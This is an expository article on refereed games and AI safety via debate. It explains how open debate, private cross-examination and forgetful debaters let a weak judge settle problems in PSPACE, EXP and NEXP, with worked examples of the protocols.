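# Cross-examination and private questioning in refereed games and AI debate

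## What a weak judge can settle by hearing two experts argue in the open

In a refereed game, two debaters argue before a judge, one that the answer to a question is yes and the other that it is no. The judge, who has far less computing power than either debater, then names the winner. Theorists in computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require, have used such games for more than four decades to find out which problems a weak judge can solve with strong but untrustworthy help. The answer depends on the rules, especially on what each participant can hear.

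Researchers in AI safety later took up the same games as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems by having them argue against each other before a human judge. Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer (the two answers may agree). They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, and each debater tries only to win. This is an open debate because both debaters see every message, and game theorists would call it a game of perfect information, like chess and Go.

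To prove results about the game, Irving and colleagues replace the person with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. The number of steps it takes may grow like a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³, but not like 2ⁿ. The debaters have no such limit. The theory assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater uses the best strategy that exists, however much computation it takes. No real system has unlimited computing power, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the assumption as too strong. Several later protocols do without it.

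### Five classes of problems

Complexity theorists measure what a judge can settle by sorting yes-or-no problems into classes. Five of them matter here.

| Class | Problems that an algorithm can solve or check with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | a short proof of each yes answer, which takes polynomial time to check | Can the variables of this logical formula take values that make it true? |
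| PSPACE | polynomial memory, and as much time as it likes | Is this formula true when "for some" and "for every" govern its variables by turns? |
| EXP | exponential time | Can White force a win from this position, in chess on an n-by-n board with no limit on the length of the game? |
| NEXP | an exponentially long proof of each yes answer, which takes exponential time to check | A small circuit computes which pairs among 2ⁿ towns have a road between them. Does some route visit every town exactly once? |

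Each class contains the one above it in the table: P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP. An algorithm with polynomial memory can solve any NP problem by trying every possible short proof in turn and reusing the same memory each time, so NP ⊆ PSPACE. A machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many states, so it either stops within exponential time or loops forever, which gives PSPACE ⊆ EXP.

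Most theorists believe that all five classes differ, but they have proved much less. The time hierarchy theorems, which show that more time lets algorithms solve more problems, separate P from EXP and NP from NEXP. At least one of the steps between P and EXP must therefore be a real enlargement, and nobody knows which. No one has proved that P differs from PSPACE, or that PSPACE differs from EXP or even from NEXP. (Irving and colleagues write that counting problems belong to a class strictly smaller than PSPACE. The strictness is a belief too.)

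Every comparison between protocols depends on whether the complexity classes involved are distinct. If P equalled PSPACE, a judge could settle nothing by hearing an open debate that it could not settle alone. A protocol that reached NEXP would likewise give the judge no advantage over open debate if PSPACE equalled NEXP. Calling such a protocol "beyond PSPACE" therefore assumes that the two classes differ, which is unproven, though few theorists doubt it.

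### A formula played as a debate

The link between open debate and PSPACE is easiest to see with a small formula, in which each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true):

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

The formula means that there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, there is a value of z that makes all three brackets true. Alice claims this is true and Bob denies it. They debate by filling in the variables from left to right. Alice picks x and z, which follow "there is" (∃), and Bob picks y, which follows "for every" (∀). The judge then checks the brackets with these values, which takes almost no effort.

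Alice opens with x = 1, which makes the first bracket true whatever y and z are. The other two brackets are both true exactly when y and z differ. Bob has to choose y before Alice chooses z, so she sets z to the opposite of his choice and wins. If she had opened with x = 0, Bob would have answered y = 0, made the first bracket false and won. The formula is true, and Alice can force a win.

Changing the order of the moves can change whether the formula is true. Suppose the formula began ∃x ∃z ∀y instead, with the same three brackets. Alice would now have to choose z before Bob chose y. Bob would copy her value, and one of the last two brackets would fail. The new formula is therefore false, and Bob can force a win.

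The same game works for any number of variables. A formula with n alternating quantifiers (the signs ∃ and ∀) takes n moves, and Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true. Irving and colleagues show how the number of moves determines which problems the judge can settle. With no moves, the judge answers alone, which gives P. With one move, Alice offers a proof and the judge checks it, which gives NP. Each further move adds one quantifier and reaches one more level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate reaches all of PSPACE, because every PSPACE problem translates, in polynomial time, into a formula of this kind.

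The idea is older than AI debate. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace it to Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's 1981 work on alternating machines, a model of computation in which "for some" steps alternate with "for every" steps.

### How a long computation becomes a short debate

A debate of polynomial length can settle the outcome of a computation that runs for exponentially many steps, because the debaters can repeatedly halve the part in dispute. Alice states where the computation ends and where it stood halfway. If her final claim is false, at least one half must contain an error, and Bob names a half that does. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, and so on. In this way, n halvings reduce a computation of 2ⁿ steps to a single step, which the judge can check.

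Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the two. She claims one in the pair 12 and 13, and one in the pair 14 and 15. Bob challenges the last pair, and Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that her figures add up and that 15 is three times five. For n-digit binary numbers, the debate needs n halvings, while the best known method of counting the primes directly takes a number of steps that grows roughly as 2 to the power n/2.

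The judge need not even read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, add a final stage in which Alice writes out every step of the judge's own calculation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge looks up only that step. If the calculation consists of m elementary logical operations, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits: the position that Bob names, the result that Alice claims there, and the two inputs to it. For a question of one million bits the paper puts the cost at around 20 bits. That figure fits a calculation about as long as the question itself; by the same formula, one whose length is the cube of the question's would cost about 63, which is still very little. (The paper uses "cross-examination" for this exchange. In most other work on debate the word means putting a question to a copy of a debater that does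 not know what happened after the copy was made.)

### What optimal play guarantees

Open debate settles a problem if the debater with the right answer can force a win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition requires the honest side to have a strategy that beats every strategy of the dishonest side. The guarantee therefore needs strong play only from the honest debater, and the verdict is still correct if the other plays badly. Li and colleagues describe honesty in such a protocol as a dominant strategy, one that a debater has no reason to abandon whatever the opponent does.

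Even with this guarantee, the judge may be unable to check the answer alone, and the transcript does not prove it. In NP, by contrast, the judge can verify a short proof without trusting anybody. Take the false formula above, in which Alice chooses both x and z before Bob moves. If she sets both to 1 and Bob carelessly answers y = 0, all three brackets come out true and the judge wrongly rules for Alice. The judge did the arithmetic correctly but mistakenly assumed that Bob would have found a winning reply if there had been one. Even for the true formula, only three of the eight possible transcripts end in a win for Alice, so a transcript picked at random would mislead the judge more often than not.

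Under the theorem, each problem in PSPACE has some polynomial-time judge before whom the right answer wins, but a particular judge may not work. Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with one judge, an image classifier they had trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. They then let two debaters, one honest and one lying, see the whole digit, commit to a label and reveal three pixels each. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. The liar still won about one game in nine, even though a search program with direct access to the judge chose the moves to make play as close to optimal as possible. Many of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. The researchers suspect this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the blank space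 that rules out an 8.

The existence of a winning strategy also doesn't mean that anyone can find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the whole line of work in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They study debaters who have to learn the judge's criteria from successive verdicts. In some cases of their model, debaters who play against each other never learn to give the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn after a constant number of mistakes. They also doubt that any physical machine will solve the hardest PSPACE problems. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that the judge's weakness need not be what limits supervision. That is a fair reading if the judge makes no errors, as the theorem assumes.

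### Why open debate stops at PSPACE

Irving and colleagues proved that open debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. It cannot settle any problem outside PSPACE, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can work out who would win without running the debate.

On the first formula above, the algorithm starts with x = 0, y = 0, z = 0, which makes the formula false. It goes back one move and tries z = 1, which also makes it false. Alice therefore loses if play begins x = 0, y = 0. Since Bob would choose that reply, x = 0 is a losing opening. The algorithm records this, erases the rest and tries x = 1. Alice then wins with z = 1 if Bob plays y = 0, and with z = 0 if he plays y = 1. So x = 1 is a winning opening, and the formula is true.

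At any moment, this backtracking search stores one transcript, a brief note for each move in it, and whatever the judge needs to evaluate the result. The judge runs in polynomial time, so it uses at most polynomial memory. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible transcripts, and the search may have to go through all of them. It can therefore take exponential time, but it needs only polynomial memory because each transcript overwrites the last.

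Random coins do not change this if the judge tosses them during the debate and announces each result. The same search still works. It takes the option with the highest chance of a yes verdict where Alice moves, the lowest where Bob moves, and the average at a coin toss. After m tosses every such chance is a fraction with denominator 2ᵐ, which takes only about m bits to store. Public-coin refereed games therefore also cannot go beyond PSPACE, a result that goes back to Christos Papadimitriou in 1983. Coins do matter when there is no opponent. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) cites the earlier result that a judge who can toss coins reaches PSPACE with a single untrusted expert. A second debater who hears everything therefore does not enlarge the class of problems such a judge can decide, but does make the judge's work much simpler, since in the formula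 game the judge only fills in values and evaluates the brackets.

The search can find the best move at each point by looking only at what may follow, because both debaters know exactly where they are in the game. If Bob's choice of y is hidden from Alice, she can no longer set z to the opposite of y and has to choose one z for both cases. On the true formula, where she was sure to win, she now has to guess and wins only half the time. The positions after y = 0 and y = 1 can no longer be solved separately, so simple backtracking gives the wrong answer.

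Two changes to the rules can take a debate beyond PSPACE, if the classes differ as theorists believe. The first is to let the judge question each debater privately. If each debater remembers everything it has seen and done, these games can decide exactly the problems in EXP, a result that *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017) credits to Feige and Kilian. The second is to copy a debater, or rewind it to an earlier point, so that it answers without knowing what it has said elsewhere. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor showed that games with such forgetful players can decide every problem in NEXP. Researchers tried cross-examination rules at OpenAI in 2019, aiming for a similar gain in AI debate.

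## Private questions to each debater: Feige and Kilian's game for exponential time

Refereed games with private questions grew out of cryptography. In *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990) imagined a judge who consults an honest, all-powerful expert over a line where an adversary can alter many of the messages. They treated this as essentially the same problem as consulting several experts, at least one honest and at least one cheating, without knowing which is which. In their example, two lawyers have studied a court case in full, and a judge with little time must get the facts from them.

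They proved that PSPACE remains the limit when all messages are public, even if the judge's coin tosses are secret. The proof assumes that the cheater hears the honest expert's message before sending its own. If the honest expert always spoke last, the judge could settle any question. It would take one bit from each expert and answer yes if the bits differed, and the honest expert would choose its bit to make the answer correct. The proof also fails if the judge can talk to each expert privately, because neither expert then knows what passes between the judge and the other. Feige and colleagues considered it a major open question whether such a judge could decide problems beyond PSPACE.

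### What Feige and Kilian proved

Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian answered it in *Making Games Short* (1997). In each round of their game, the judge sends a private message to each debater and gets a private reply from each. It writes both questions before it reads either reply. The judge also tosses coins that the debaters cannot see. The debater with the right answer must have a strategy that wins with high probability (two thirds is a common threshold) whatever the other debater does. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, state the two theorems:

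- With one round, the judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.
- With a number of rounds that may grow polynomially with the length n of the question, the judge can settle exactly the problems in EXP.

Each use of "exactly" means that a protocol exists for every problem in the class and for no problem outside it. For EXP, Gutoski and Watrous (2004), in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, credit the protocol to Feige and Kilian and the limit to Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo, whose 1992 algorithm determines the winner of such a game in exponential time.

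The EXP protocol was new because of its high winning probability. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, recounts that she, Koller and Peter Shor had already reached EXP in 1995 under a laxer standard. The chance of a yes verdict only had to be at least one half when the answer was yes, and below one half when it was no, so the gap between the two probabilities could be far too small for a judge to notice by replaying the game.

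The effect of the gap is clearest in games where each side makes a single move and a small circuit computes the payoff. Finding the exact value of such a game is at least as hard as any problem in EXP. Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues showed in *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* that approximating the value is much easier. A randomised polynomial-time algorithm can do it using a solver for NP problems. Feige and Kilian showed that a judge with polynomially many rounds can decide any problem in EXP while keeping a wide gap.

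### Why halving the computation is not enough

The halving argument of open debate works for PSPACE because a machine with polynomial memory has a short state, which Alice can write down. A machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps may fill 2¹⁰⁰ memory cells, too many to write down in a debate. Bob could challenge a single cell instead, but settling the dispute could take up to 2¹⁰⁰ moves. Each cell depends on only a few cells one step earlier, so Alice would say what those contained, Bob would pick the one she has wrong, and the dispute would move back by only one step.

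The protocol described here is Kol and Raz's version, which combines Feige and Kilian's one-round protocol with a 2008 method by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum for checking work that a client has handed to a powerful computer. A computation can be written as a table with one row for each step and one column for each memory cell. In Kol and Raz's version, the table is a circuit, a network of logic gates arranged in rows. The bottom row holds the question, and the top row holds the answer. Each entry above the bottom row is computed from two entries in the row below it.

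Alice says the answer is yes and Bob says it is no. Each can compute the whole table, but the judge knows only the question and the rule for filling in the table. For a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps on 2¹⁰⁰ cells, the table has d = 2¹⁰⁰ rows and about s = 2²⁰⁰ gates. To halve the table, the judge has to ask for a few numbers and determine from them whether Alice and Bob have the same middle row in mind.

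### Testing a whole row at one point

Two rows can differ in a single place, so looking up a random entry would not be enough to tell them apart. The game therefore extends each row into a much longer list, called its low-degree extension. Even a small difference between two rows makes their longer lists differ almost everywhere.

This example uses arithmetic in a field of 101 elements, the whole numbers from 0 to 100, where every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101. Because 101 is prime, division also works, except by zero. For a row of six bits at positions 0 to 5, exactly one polynomial of degree at most 5 has those bits as its values at those positions. The polynomial also gives values at the other 95 positions, from 6 to 100.

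Suppose Alice's row and Bob's row are the same except that the first bit is 1 in hers and 0 in his. A judge who compares one random entry of the original rows will miss the difference five times in six. But the two extensions are different polynomials of degree at most 5, so they agree at no more than five positions, which here are positions 1 to 5. They differ by 100 at position 6 and by 95 at position 7, and they also differ at every later position. A judge who compares the extensions at a random one of the 101 positions will therefore find the difference with probability 96/101, or about 95%. The probability is at least this high for any two different polynomials of degree at most 5.

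For long rows, Kol and Raz use polynomials in several variables. They give each entry an address with m coordinates, each with h possible values, where h is log₂ s rounded up. When s = 2²⁰⁰, there are 27 coordinates with 200 possible values each, and the field has about 2.6 billion elements. The judge can then name any point of an extended row in 864 bits, although the row itself may have 2¹⁰⁰ entries. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends the same kind of counting to several variables. With fields of this size, a false polynomial passes a random test with probability below 1/h, here one in 200.

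### Keeping the point secret

Suppose the judge asks Alice and Bob for the value of the same row at the same random point. If they agree, the value is right, since one of them is honest. But the rest of the row could still be false, because a liar who knows the point can give the true value there and lie everywhere else. The judge therefore needs Alice to commit to values at many points at once, without her knowing where it will compare her answers with Bob's.

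For each row it inspects, the judge draws a random curve through the extended row, so that each number t picks out a point. It also draws a secret random t. It sends Alice the whole curve, and she must reply with a polynomial that gives the row's value at every t. It sends Bob only the point at the secret t, and he replies with one number. Neither debater sees what the judge sent the other. The judge then evaluates Alice's polynomial at the secret t and compares the result with Bob's number.

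If Alice saw Bob's point, she could cheat. Let the true values along her curve be t² + 4, again in the field of 101 elements. The judge will later rely on her polynomial at t = 0 and t = 1, where the true values are 4 and 5. She finds Bob's point on her curve at t = 40 and sends t² + 4 + (t − 40). At t = 40 this gives the true value, 89, so she passes the test. At t = 0 and t = 1 it gives 65 and 67 instead of 4 and 5.

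Bob's reply would help her almost as much. If she heard him answer 89 before she replied, she could solve t² + 4 = 89 and learn that the secret t was 40 or 61. She could then send t² + 4 + (t − 40)(t − 61), which is correct at both values but wrong at 0 and 1. The judge must therefore keep both the questions and the replies private.

If Alice sees neither, she has to guess. The judge never picks 0 or 1 as the secret t, which leaves 99 possibilities. A false polynomial of degree at most 5 matches the true one at no more than five of them, so the judge catches her with probability at least 94/99.

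With this comparison, the judge can search the table by halving. Alice and Bob disagree about the top row. The bottom row is the question, so the judge can compute any point of its extension, and a debater who gives a false value there loses at once. The judge then compares the debaters' values at the secret point in the middle row. The dispute lies in the upper half of the table if they agree and in the lower half if they disagree. After 100 halvings, the judge has two neighbouring rows. The debaters agree on a value at a point in the lower row, which must be correct because one of them is honest, and disagree at a point in the upper row.

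### From one row to the next

The judge still has to decide who is right about the upper row. An AND gate multiplies its two input bits, and an OR gate turns bits p and q into p + q − pq. Every entry of the upper row is therefore a simple polynomial in two entries of the row below. If V is the extension of the upper row and W that of the lower row, then at any point z

V(z) = the sum, over all pairs of addresses (a, b), of β(z, a, b) × W(a) × W(b).

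The weight β records which gates feed which. In the running example, the sum has about 10¹²⁴ terms, too many for anyone to read out. The judge uses the sum-check, a technique from around 1990 that reduces a sum to one term by fixing one variable at a time.

A sum with two variables, each 0 or 1, shows how it works. Let g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y + 1. Its four values are 1, 2, 3 and 7, which add up to 13, but Alice claims the sum is 14.

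1. The judge asks Alice for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a polynomial in x. The true one is 7x + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13. She needs 14, so she sends a false one, 8x + 3.
2. The judge picks a random x, say 50. Alice's polynomial gives 100 there and the true one gives 50. She now has to defend the claim that g(50, 0) + g(50, 1) is 100.
3. The judge asks for g(50, y) as a polynomial in y. The true one is 50y. To reach a total of 100, Alice sends 50y + 25.
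4. The judge picks a random y, say 10. Alice's polynomial gives 20. The judge works out g(50, 10) for itself, gets 96, and rules against her.

The check works only if Alice doesn't know the random numbers when she writes her polynomials. If she had known that x would be 50, she would have sent 58x + 79. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 14 in this field, and its value at x = 50 is 50, which is the true value. All her later claims could then be true, and the false total would pass.

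With a single debater, the judge can keep each number secret simply by naming it after the polynomial has arrived, which costs a round for each variable. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's method works in this way and goes through the table row by row, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to the depth d. For a table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows this is hopeless. An opponent lets the judge skip most of the rows, by comparing the two debaters' answers far apart in the table. (A second expert on the same side, questioned apart, helps in a different way and takes the judge to NEXP.)

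The opponent also lets the judge send all the questions of a sum-check at once. For each stage, the judge fixes some of the variables and gives Alice a curve and Bob a straight line through the possible values of those variables. Each debater replies with a polynomial for the remaining sum along that curve or line. Bob's line starts at a secret position on Alice's curve for the same stage. Alice's curve for the next stage, which has one more variable fixed, passes through values that the judge took from a secret position on Bob's line. Alice does not know the disputed point in the upper row either, so her polynomials must cover every point on her curve for that row.

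With all the replies in hand, the judge checks them in order, starting from the stage at which every variable is fixed:

1. It reads Alice's polynomial for the lower row at t = 0 and t = 1. The judge chose the curve so that these two points are the pair (a, b) at which the sum-check ends. The polynomial has already passed the comparison with Bob's number. Multiplying the two values by the weight gives one term of the sum.
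2. It compares this term with Bob's polynomial at the secret position on his line. If they differ, Bob loses.
3. It compares the start of Bob's polynomial with Alice's polynomial for the same stage, at the secret position on her curve. If they differ, Alice loses.
4. It adds up the values of Alice's polynomial over the h possible values of the last fixed variable. This gives the sum with one variable fewer fixed, which the judge compares with Bob's polynomial for that stage at his next secret position. If they differ, Bob loses.
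5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no variable is fixed. The result is the value of the upper row at the disputed point. The judge rules for Bob if this equals the number he gave during the search, and for Alice otherwise.

In the running example, the judge makes 110 comparisons for a pair of rows, but the risk of error does not add up across them. One debater is honest, so every polynomial before the first false one is correct. The judge therefore compares the first false polynomial with a true value, at a position its sender does not know. This comparison misses the false polynomial with probability below 1/h, and otherwise the game ends there.

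Both debaters would gain by eavesdropping. If Alice saw Bob's lines, she could find where each one starts on her own curve and send a polynomial that is correct at that position but wrong at the h values that the judge adds up in step 4. If Bob saw Alice's curves, he could work out the secret positions on his own lines and send polynomials that are correct at those positions but wrong at the start of each line. In step 3 the judge would then find that Alice's true value differs from Bob's false one and rule against Alice, even though she was honest.

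The judge protects these positions by asking each debater questions that carry no information about that debater's own secret positions. Encryption would not work, because a debater with unlimited computing power can break any code. A line in this field has a fixed start and a random second point, so the point at any given position other than the start is equally likely to be any point. When the judge builds Alice's next curve from a point on Bob's line, her curve looks the same to her whatever came before it, and Bob's later questions do not reveal which position the judge used. Kol and Raz prove this separately for each kind of secret position. The proof requires that the debaters cannot talk to each other or listen in, and that the judge's coins stay secret.

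### Trading rounds for communication

Each halving of the table takes one round, but the judge can use fewer rounds if it inspects more rows in each. For a circuit with s gates and depth d, Kol and Raz give a protocol with r rounds in which the participants exchange at most d^(1/r) × (a fixed power of log s) bits, for every whole number r from 1 to log₂ d. In each of the first r − 1 rounds, the judge asks about roughly 2d^(1/r) rows at once and keeps only the rows between two of them. In the last round, it runs the sum-checks for all the remaining rows together.

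| Rounds r | d^(1/r) when d = 2¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10³⁰ |
| 2 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | about 1 million |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 32 |

Once r reaches about log d / log log s, which is 13 in this example, d^(1/r) falls to about log s. The length of the whole conversation is then only a fixed power of log s.

This gives the protocol half of Feige and Kilian's EXP theorem. A problem in EXP leads to a table whose size s and depth d are exponential in a polynomial of n, so the logarithms of s and d are polynomial in n, and so are the number of rounds and the number of bits.

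The PSPACE theorem comes from the same formula at r = 1, which gives d × (a power of log s). This stays manageable if the table is shallow, however wide it is. For a machine with q bits of memory, a circuit can treat all pairs of its 2^q states at once. State A leads to state B within a given number of steps if A leads to some state M, and M leads to B, each within half that number. Checking every M in parallel takes about q rows of gates, and q halvings cover the whole computation. The depth is therefore about q², which is polynomial in n, even though the circuit has exponentially many gates. The circuit carries out the same halving argument as open debate, and a single round of private questions can check all of it.

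The formula shows only what the judge can achieve. A separate part of Feige and Kilian's theorem shows that one round cannot go beyond PSPACE.

Step 1 of the sum-check uses the weight β, which depends on the wiring of a circuit far too large for the judge to read. Kol and Raz therefore assume that the wiring is regular enough for a machine with memory proportional to log s to generate it. The table of an ordinary computation can meet this condition because the same rule produces every row. Computing one weight is then a small PSPACE problem, so the judge can ask both debaters for the weight and, if they disagree, have them play a one-round game about it. This would add two rounds, which Kol and Raz avoid by having the judge send, in the last round, questions for every disagreement about a weight that could still arise. These questions are few enough to add little to the protocol. The judge's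 running time is then roughly the number of bits the protocol uses, plus the time to compute one point of the bottom row's extension from the question.

The honest debater has much more work to do, since it must fill in the table. This takes time polynomial in s, which for a problem in EXP is exponential in the length of the question. For an everyday computation s is modest, and Kol and Raz have in mind a client who hires two competing cloud companies to do the same computation and gets the right result if at least one of them is reliable. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum independently had the same idea and found a similar one-round protocol. The client in this scheme is a program that does exact arithmetic in a finite field, which is very different from a person judging an argument in words.

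### Games with a fixed number of rounds

Feige and Kilian's theorems cover games with one round and with polynomially many, but not the numbers in between, such as two or ten. Gutoski and Watrous wrote in 2004 that little seemed to be known about this range. Games in which each debater takes a constant number of turns might correspond to PSPACE, EXP, or something in between. *Class Description*, an undated entry in an online catalogue of complexity classes, lists as open whether every constant number of rounds gives PSPACE.

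The answer is known for some related cases. The game stays within PSPACE if the judge asks nothing and each debater sends one message. According to the same entry, it also stays within PSPACE if the judge asks each debater one question, even if the judge can read one debater's reply before writing the other's question.

Kol and Raz's formula gives a reason why a second or a tenth round has not brought progress. With r rounds and n^c bits of communication, for some constant c, the protocol handles circuits of depth up to about n^(cr). For any fixed r, this depth is polynomial, and an algorithm with polynomial memory can evaluate such a circuit by backtracking if the wiring is regular. The protocol therefore stays in PSPACE. If r grows even as slowly as log n, the depth exceeds every polynomial, and no one knows how to fit all such computations into polynomial memory. Nobody has ruled out a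 better protocol that does more with two rounds.

With polynomially many rounds, the class is still EXP when the judge and the debaters can exchange quantum messages, according to another entry in *Class Description*.

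## Why private questions stop at EXP, and what a forgetful player adds

The proof that a judge who asks private questions can decide only problems in EXP uses Koller and Megiddo's 1992 algorithm, which finds the best strategies in a two-player game with hidden information. The game must be zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and both players must have perfect recall, meaning that they remember everything they have seen and done. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, a diagram that branches at every move and coin toss and has one endpoint for each way the game can go.

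If the messages and the judge's coin tosses in a refereed game total m bits, the game tree has up to 2ᵐ endpoints. The judge works in polynomial time, so m is at most polynomial in the length of the question, and the tree is at most exponentially large. An algorithm whose running time grows as the cube of the tree's size would take about 2³ᵐ steps, which is still exponential time. A computer with that much time can therefore build the whole tree, run the judge's calculation at every endpoint and work out who wins.

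The hard part is solving the tree in time polynomial in its size. The textbook method lists each player's pure strategies, which are plans that fix a move for every situation the player might face. With 2ᵐ situations and two moves in each, there are 2 to the power 2ᵐ plans. Searching through them takes doubly exponential time, and would only show that the problems the judge can decide belong to a class far larger than EXP.

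### Counting sequences instead of plans

Koller and Megiddo avoided this by counting sequences instead of plans. A sequence is the list of moves a player has made on the way to some position. Positions that look the same to a player form a single decision point, because the player has to treat them alike. Suppose the judge sends Alice one of ten yes-or-no questions. She has ten decision points, and a plan fixes her answer at each, so she has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans. But she answers only one question in any one game, so she has only 21 sequences: the empty one, before she has answered, and two for each question. With a hundred questions, she would have about 10³⁰ plans and 201 sequences.

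The sequence form describes a game through these sequences. Several researchers found the idea independently, starting with Romanovskii in 1962. In 1994 Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel used it to write a game as a linear program about as large as the game tree. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, and standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time.

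The formula game of open debate, with Bob's choice of y now hidden from Alice, is small enough to solve by hand in this way:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

Bob still sees Alice's x before he picks y, and Alice remembers it when she picks z, so she has perfect recall. Write p₀ and p₁ for the probabilities that she opens with x = 0 and x = 1, and p₁₀ for the probability that she plays x = 1 and then z = 0, with p₀₀, p₀₁ and p₁₁ defined in the same way. These weights describe a possible strategy if none is negative and

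p₀ + p₁ = 1, p₀₀ + p₀₁ = p₀, p₁₀ + p₁₁ = p₁.

Each equation splits the weight of a sequence among the moves that can follow it. If Alice opens with x = 0, Bob plays y = 0 and wins. If she opens with x = 1, she needs z to differ from y, so her overall chance of winning is p₁₁ if Bob answers y = 0 and p₁₀ if he answers y = 1. Bob picks the answer that gives her the smaller chance, which we call v. The linear program maximizes v subject to v ≤ p₁₀, v ≤ p₁₁ and the equations above. Since p₁₀ and p₁₁ add up to at most 1, v cannot exceed one half. Alice reaches one half by always playing x = 1 and tossing a fair coin for z.

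The same method works for larger games. The program has one unknown for each of Alice's sequences and one number like v for each of Bob's decision points, and every constraint applies to a weighted sum of these. Solving it gives the exact value of the game, so the EXP limit holds even if the judge's verdict only has to be right slightly more often than not.

### Where the method fails

The equations assume that a player can reach each decision point by only one sequence of its own moves, which is always true if the player remembers its moves. A forgetful player may reach the same decision point by several sequences, in which case there is no single weight to divide among the player's next moves.

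Take three towns, A, B and C, with a road between each pair. Alice claims she can colour each town black or white so that neighbours always differ, which is impossible. The judge picks a road at random and asks her for the colours of its two ends, one after the other: A then B, B then C, or C then A. She wins if the colours differ. If she keeps her memory between questions, she can answer "black" to the first and "white" to the second and win every time.

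Now suppose she forgets each question once she has answered it and cannot tell whether another came before. "What colour is B?" is then a single decision point, whether it comes first or second, so in effect she must choose one colour for each town. Whatever colours she chooses, at least one road joins two towns of the same colour, so she wins at most two games in three.

A linear program that gave "B asked first" and "B asked after A" separate weights would return a winning chance of 1, which is the answer for an Alice with a memory. The correct calculation has to use the same probability in both places. If a, b and c are the probabilities that she calls A, B and C black, she answers "A black, then B white" with probability a(1 − b), which multiplies two unknowns. Her overall chance of winning is

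⅔ (a + b + c − ab − bc − ca),

whose largest value is ⅔, and this is not a weighted sum. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) shows that such games and polynomials in several variables correspond one to one, so solving the games is as hard as certain difficult problems about real numbers. The bridge in the title is also the card game, in which partners may not tell each other what they hold. Its bidding suggested some restrictions under which polynomial time is enough.

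A fast method is unlikely to exist for forgetful players in general. The three-town game can be extended to a map of any size, with three colours allowed. The game tree stays small, with nine endpoints for each road. A forgetful Alice can be sure of winning exactly when the map can be coloured so that all neighbours differ, and deciding whether this is possible is among the hardest problems in NP. An algorithm that solved such games in time polynomial in the size of the tree would therefore solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a forgetful player can guarantee a given payoff, and that the problem is harder still when both players forget.

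### Forgetting as a fixed table of answers

Forgetting makes a game harder to solve but also more useful to a judge. In the three-town game, an Alice who remembers wins with a false claim, so the judge learns nothing from her, whereas a forgetful Alice loses at least a third of the time.

A forgetful player can still toss coins, but it does so before the game. Feigenbaum describes it as essential to the theory that players use mixed strategies, which means that each draws one complete plan at random and then follows it throughout. If Alice remembers none of her earlier exchanges, her plan amounts to a table with one answer for each question she might hear. The table can have exponentially many entries, and the judge can look up any of them without affecting the rest. A player with perfect recall can instead adapt each lie to the ones it has already told. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in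 *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, write that imperfect recall makes players "essentially act as oracles", and they call it a strong assumption.

The exponentially long proof behind a yes answer in NEXP is too long for any debater to read aloud to the judge, but a forgetful debater's table can hold it. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, worked out how far the judge's reach depends on which debater forgets. Together with the results for open debate and for private questions, their findings give this picture:

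| What the debaters see and remember | What the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| Both see every message | PSPACE |
| Private questions, and both remember | EXP |
| Only the debater arguing "yes" forgets | NEXP |
| Only the debater arguing "no" forgets | coNEXP (every no answer has an exponentially long proof) |
| Both forget | at least EXP with an NP oracle |

The NEXP entry is exact, and the tree shows why the judge can't decide problems outside NEXP. An exponentially long proof can list the tables that the yes-debater mixes and how often it uses each. Exponentially many tables are enough, because only the chances of reaching the exponentially many endpoints matter. Since the opponent remembers everything, a computer can find the opponent's best reply by working up from the bottom of the tree. It can therefore check in exponential time that the yes-debater still wins often enough.

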